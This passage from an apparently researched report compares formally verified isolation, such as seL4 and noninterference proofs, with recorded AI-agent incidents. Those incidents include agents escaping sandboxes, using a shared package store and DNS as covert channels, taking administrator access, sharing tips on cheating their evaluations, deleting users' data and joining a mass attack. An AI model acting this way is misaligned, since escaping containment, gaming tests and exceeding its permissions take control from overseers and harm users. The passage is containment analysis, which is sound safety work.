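| Fourth Anthropic case | January | Anthropic found it in August, after its first search had missed it |
| AISI's test | July 25–28 | A security alert on July 28 |

The attack on Hugging Face prompted the searches that uncovered the Medicare breach and Anthropic's cases. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 therefore reflects companies looking harder, and is not by itself evidence that agents had become more dangerous. Victims may also fail to notice intrusions. Anthropic reached two of the organisations in its first three cases, and neither had detected the intrusion.

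Even when a company publishes the number of runs it searched, the rate of harmful runs can be misleading. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, the rate was about one in 12, nearly 2,000 times higher. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude might have had internet access, whereas AISI counted runs of a difficult hacking exercise in which every agent had it. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four. Those transcripts cover so many kinds of work that a rate based on them would be of little use to an operator.

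Most of the 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face joined after reading other agents' messages, so their decisions were not independent. Counting the attack as one incident or as 700 would not help an operator who runs a single agent.

Published counts also depend on which companies disclose most. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 are from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three are from OpenAI. This split probably reflects the companies' reporting habits more than differences between their models. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

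Outsiders revealed at least one case before OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in their evaluations. OpenAI did not say when it learned of this. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated such behaviour as a research question and that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing it.

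*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. These records would help explain individual incidents, but estimating how often incidents occur would also require records of runs without incidents. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when the cases occurred.

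## Comparing the guarantees with the agent failures

None of the agents in the published incidents ran on a certified aircraft computer or a formally verified kernel, so the incidents do not show any of the older guarantees failing. We can still ask which guarantee would have addressed each failure, and whether the system that failed met that guarantee's assumptions.

| Failure | What was shared | Guarantee that addresses it | Assumption it needs | Did the assumption hold? |
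|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container escape under test (SandboxEscapeBench) | The host kernel and the tools that set up containers | Partitioning, noninterference | The kernel and its configuration are correct | No, researchers planted a weakness in every sandbox |
| Loss of the surrounding virtual machine (OpenAI, July 9) | Probably the virtual machine's kernel | Partitioning, noninterference | The kernel and its configuration are correct | Evidently not, but OpenAI does not give the cause |
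| Shared service used as an unintended channel (OpenAI, from May) | A package store and a login | Noninterference | The policy forbids agents to pass data through the store | No, the login let agents leave files there for others |
| Shared service overloaded (OpenAI, July 4) | The store's capacity | Scheduling, partitioning | Something limits the agents' total demand, and they cannot change the limit | No, their activity brought the store down |
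| Internet left open by misconfiguration (Anthropic) | A network connection | Partitioning, noninterference | The configuration matches the intended policy | No |
| Harm within granted permissions (files and databases deleted by GPT-5.6) | The users' own data | None | None would help | Does not apply |

The older guarantees fit the first two rows best, but even there a formally verified kernel would not be enough, because agents can also get out through other software. Two thirds of SandboxEscapeBench's tasks involve the software that sets up and manages containers, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package store.

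### A store that many agents could reach

If OpenAI had put each agent in its own seL4 partition and the package store in another, the policy would have had to let each agent send requests to the store and receive packages from it. Agent A could then leave a note in the store for agent B to read. The intransitive definition of noninterference keeps A's note in the purged run, because the store acts after A does and the policy allows A to send to the store and the store to send to B. B would read the same note in the full and purged runs, so the agents could have built their message board without violating noninterference.

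If the store ran on another machine, the theorem would not cover it at all.

OpenAI had deliberately issued the login that the agents used, so the channel resulted from policy rather than an oversight. JFrog, which makes the store's software, instead describes the login as "an upload credential left behind". Removing the login did not close the channel, because even a request that appears only to read something can change what a service stores.

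JFrog advises operators to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach. Removing the package store can still leave others, such as DNS, the service most networked computers rely on to look up internet addresses. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of an internal model in September after an agent used DNS to contact a remote chatbot.

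The overloaded store is the only failure in the table that scheduling theory addresses. The theory's equations add up the demand from every task, so engineers must know how many tasks there are and how often each can start. In a hypothetical example, a store can answer 1,000 requests a second and each agent may send two a second. The store can serve 400 agents, but 1,200 agents would overload it with 2,400 requests a second, even if each agent stayed within its limit.

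Heiser explains that the mixed-criticality version of seL4 can address this problem by counting a service's processor time against the program that requested the work. But the kernel can do this only for programs it runs itself, so a store on another machine would need its own limits. Some agents had administrator access to OpenAI's store by July 4 and might have been able to change any limits inside it.

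### An open connection on a proved kernel

Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake. The equivalent mistake on seL4 would be to give the agent a capability for a network channel it should not have. The security theorems would still hold, because they state that the agent can do only what its capabilities allow, and these would now include the channel. The agent would get out as easily as it would from a misconfigured container.

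The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that users may expect the kernel to have properties that nobody has proved. Andronick, who heads the foundation, warns in *Overview what's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that inappropriate claims about seL4 could have serious consequences in real systems.

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) models the configuration of an ARINC 653 system as fixed at build time, so a reviewer can check it once and expect it to stay the same.

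OpenAI's research environment changes often, and OpenAI's report concludes that establishing a guarantee once is not enough. According to the report, gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. OpenAI plans to have its own AI agents attack the environment regularly to check that the restrictions still hold. This is a sensible response to constant change, but it replaces a guarantee with tests that can miss a gap.

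### Rules about permitted actions

To stop an agent from deleting a database it can legitimately reach, an operator needs a rule that restricts that action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives example rules for the cluster manager Kubernetes that forbid agents to delete running workloads or reduce them to zero copies. An agent has to submit a deletion as a proposal instead.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) runs verified checks of this kind on seL4. It points out that the usual way of describing an seL4 system specifies which components may communicate but not what their requests may contain. It therefore adds a checker and proves that, for every policy and every request:

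*the checker accepts the request ⇔ the policy allows the request*

The checker reads the policy as data, so an operator can change the policy without repeating the proof. However, the checker would also enforce a mistaken policy exactly as written. Rashidi finds that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes the policy's author is honest, and that none deals with mistakes in writing the policy.

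The paper lists nine assumptions, three of them about the seL4 deployment. Joining proofs about programs that run on seL4 to the kernel's own proofs is also difficult. Sison describes a "long-unbridged" gap between seL4's specifications and what such programs, once verified, would need.

### The case for borrowing from the older designs

The best argument that these guarantees transfer to AI agents is that a good boundary does not depend on how the agent behaves. *Containment Verification* assumes that the model can produce any output, and proves that the software through which the agent acts enforces the policy regardless. The seL4 proofs similarly assume that every program is malicious. A test of today's models may be out of date in months, but these proofs would still apply to a more capable model. The *Containment Verification* guarantee covers only rules about the events included in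 its formal model, so it would not cover an agent that found a route left out of that model.

Microsoft reached a similar position from experience with its Azure SRE Agent, which Jaloza (2026) describes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*. Human review made the agent safer but limited its autonomy, while permanent credentials preserved that autonomy at greater risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control out of the model and into the software around it.

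Engineers also argue for giving agents as little access, and trusting as little code, as possible. After testing GPT-5.6-Cyber, Trail of Bits recommended both, along with logging, active monitoring, time limits and a fresh environment for each use. The test also supports removing unnecessary features, since the agent found a memory flaw in the virtual machine's display code but could not use it because the engineer had turned the display off.

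*Agentic AI-RAN Empowering Synergetic Sensing, Communication, Computing, and Control* (2026) proposes fixed allocation for mobile networks, with communication and control kept in predictable domains, separate from the AI models, so that bursts of AI work do not delay them. It suggests dividing a graphics processor with Nvidia's MIG and running software in containers. The interference measurements are a reason for caution about both, especially containers.

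Safety standards may require an integrator to show that an AI agent is isolated from critical software. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) describes a rule, like the one for aircraft, that assigns the highest integrity level to all safety functions sharing a platform unless engineers can show that they are independent. An AI agent could not plausibly meet the standard for flight-control software, so it could share a computer with such software only if the isolation were convincing.

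Robot and vehicle developers already separate neural networks from safety-critical software. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that developers typically run the two on different computers, but that hypervisors are becoming the usual choice where size, weight and power are limited. Developers prefer small hypervisors that control the hardware directly, because these have less code to attack. An agent that writes its own programs is harder to contain than these networks, which have a defined task such as recognising obstacles.

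The HACMS trials are evidence that engineers can add strong isolation to existing systems, and Murray, Heiser and colleagues report that the engineers need no training in formal methods to do so. Heiser mentions a later test at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, where DARPA invited people to "steal this drone" and nobody compromised the seL4-based system. However, these systems were vehicles with a known set of components, which agents rarely have.

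### Changing tools and open networks

*Sandlock* describes what agents actually run: commands that the model has just generated, scripts fetched during the task and plug-ins of unknown origin.

Heiser explains that in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, designers fix the components and their permitted connections when they configure the system. They can do this because the way an embedded system should share its resources does not suddenly change unless someone has compromised it. An agent's resource needs, however, can change suddenly during ordinary work. It may need almost no memory to read a file, then a great deal to compile a large program.

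The need for general-purpose software is the easiest of these objections to answer, because an agent in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 can install tools without changing the partition around it. LionsOS can also run Windows, and the programme for the September 2026 seL4 summit included a live demonstration of this.

Researchers are also relaxing the fixed schedule. Until June 2026, seL4's information-flow proof required a schedule compiled into the kernel, which gave each partition the same windows of processor time for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft (2026) added and verified a way to load different schedules. A system can now use long windows while its virtual machines start, then shorter ones so that each partition responds faster. Developers still have to prepare for these phases, so the change helps less with an agent whose needs are unpredictable.

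Software updates create a sharper conflict. Trail of Bits now considers rapid updates a requirement, whereas aircraft manufacturers avoid frequent changes because each one may need new evidence. Scholl, of the engineering company ABB, describes a possible compromise in the seL4 Foundation's summit programme. ABB is evaluating seL4 for control systems in energy and transport, with a mechanism for updating the non-critical software without disturbing the isolation or timing of the certified functions. An agent would presumably be part of the non-critical software.

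The hardest objection to answer concerns network access. A kernel can restrict an agent to one connection, but it cannot make the service at the other end safe. Green points out that OpenAI allowed its agents only one route to the network, the package store. Even with access this limited, the agents got out through the store. Rajan, a keynote speaker at the same seL4 summit, described the general problem by saying that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability."

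Isolation around an agent also does little to separate the agent's own tasks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with ordinary processes, which cannot read each other's memory. When an agent uses several tools, the results all go into the same model context, the text that the model works from. The agents studied in the paper had no deliberate policy for keeping these results apart. If one result contains a stranger's instructions, the model may follow them during its next task, even when the agent runs on a proved kernel.

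### Proposals for agent kernels

Several projects take ideas from verified kernels, but they differ greatly in what they have proved. A "kernel" in agent software can also provide much weaker isolation than an operating system kernel. *AgentKernel* (2026) reviews existing agent platforms and finds that AIOS agents on the same server share a single Python memory space. They can bypass the platform's system calls, so nothing enforces the separation between them. Another platform, SmythOS, runs tools without isolation by default.

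*AgenticOS* (2026) argues that operating-system capabilities should enforce the boundary around an agent, not only prompt filters, lists of approved tools or application sandboxes. It cites seL4 to show that researchers can prove kernel isolation. The capabilities it proposes would specify both a resource, as seL4's do, and the task for which the agent may use it. This would address some of the harm an agent can do within its permissions. But seL4's proofs concern objects such as memory pages, and would not establish that a program had correctly judged the purpose of an action.

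Rashidi describes a related system, PORTICO, which gives an agent temporary permissions and withdraws each one as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. Temporary permissions suit an agent's changing work better than fixed ones, but the agent could still misuse a permission while it has it.

*Right to History* (2026) presents PunkGo, a kernel that checks and records what agents do. The design treats the agents, their tools and the network as untrusted, but assumes that the kernel's code is correct. The paper compares this with seL4 before it was verified, and leaves a machine-checked proof to future work. PunkGo is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors but does not guarantee that the kernel makes the right decisions.

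Two open-source projects report computer-checked results on their own websites. InferNode runs agents on a small operating system. It uses one tool to check a model of the system for escapes through the file system, and another to check properties of the kernel's C code. Coproduct checks the Rust code that makes its security decisions and reports roughly 277 theorems about the security core. It also plans to compare the Rust code with a mathematical model on millions of random inputs. Neither project's checks prove that its whole system is correct.

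Carrels comes closer to running changing workloads on seL4 itself. In the summit programme, Zhu describes it as a platform for containers that an operator can create, destroy and move while the system runs. It builds on LionsOS and aims to keep the small trusted computing base and fine-grained access control. The intended workloads are microservices, small programs that together make up a larger online service. Zhu reports low overhead in preliminary tests, but these results do not show how well Carrels would contain a hostile agent.

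HACMS remains the closest published trial of that, but its testers attacked from a partition that held a camera program. A useful agent would probably need a wider connection to other services than that program had.

### Proof results and escape rates

seL4's record of no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009 is not directly comparable with Claude Mythos Preview's 76 escapes in 90 runs of SandboxEscapeBench, which uses deliberately weakened sandboxes. Neither figure estimates how often an agent would escape in ordinary use.

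To get from a benchmark score to a field rate, an operator would need at least two more numbers:

*escape rate = share of runs with such a weakness × share of those in which the agent tries × share of attempts that succeed*

The benchmark estimates only the last number, the chance that an escape attempt succeeds when such a weakness exists, at about 84% for Mythos Preview. Suppose that one run in 100 has a weakness like those in the benchmark, and that the agent tries to escape in one of every 1,000 of those runs. The escape rate would be about one in 119,000 runs. If half of the runs had such a weakness and an attacker made the agent try every time, the rate would be about 42%. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and the benchmark gives no reason to prefer either.

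A proof rules out the kind of escape it covers if its assumptions hold, but it gives no probability of escape if one of them is false. Someone could try to estimate how often operators misconfigure seL4, but that would be a fact about operators, not a consequence of the proof.

Counts of checks are also hard to compare. InferNode reports 113 assertions with no failures, and Coproduct reports 113 checks. The projects checked different properties of different code, and either count could have been higher if the developers had split the same work into smaller checks.

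Rashidi reports that Open Agent Passport, which checks each action before an agent's tool carries it out, reduced attackers' success rate in a test from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. The result covers only the attacks in the test and assumes that nobody has compromised the checking software.
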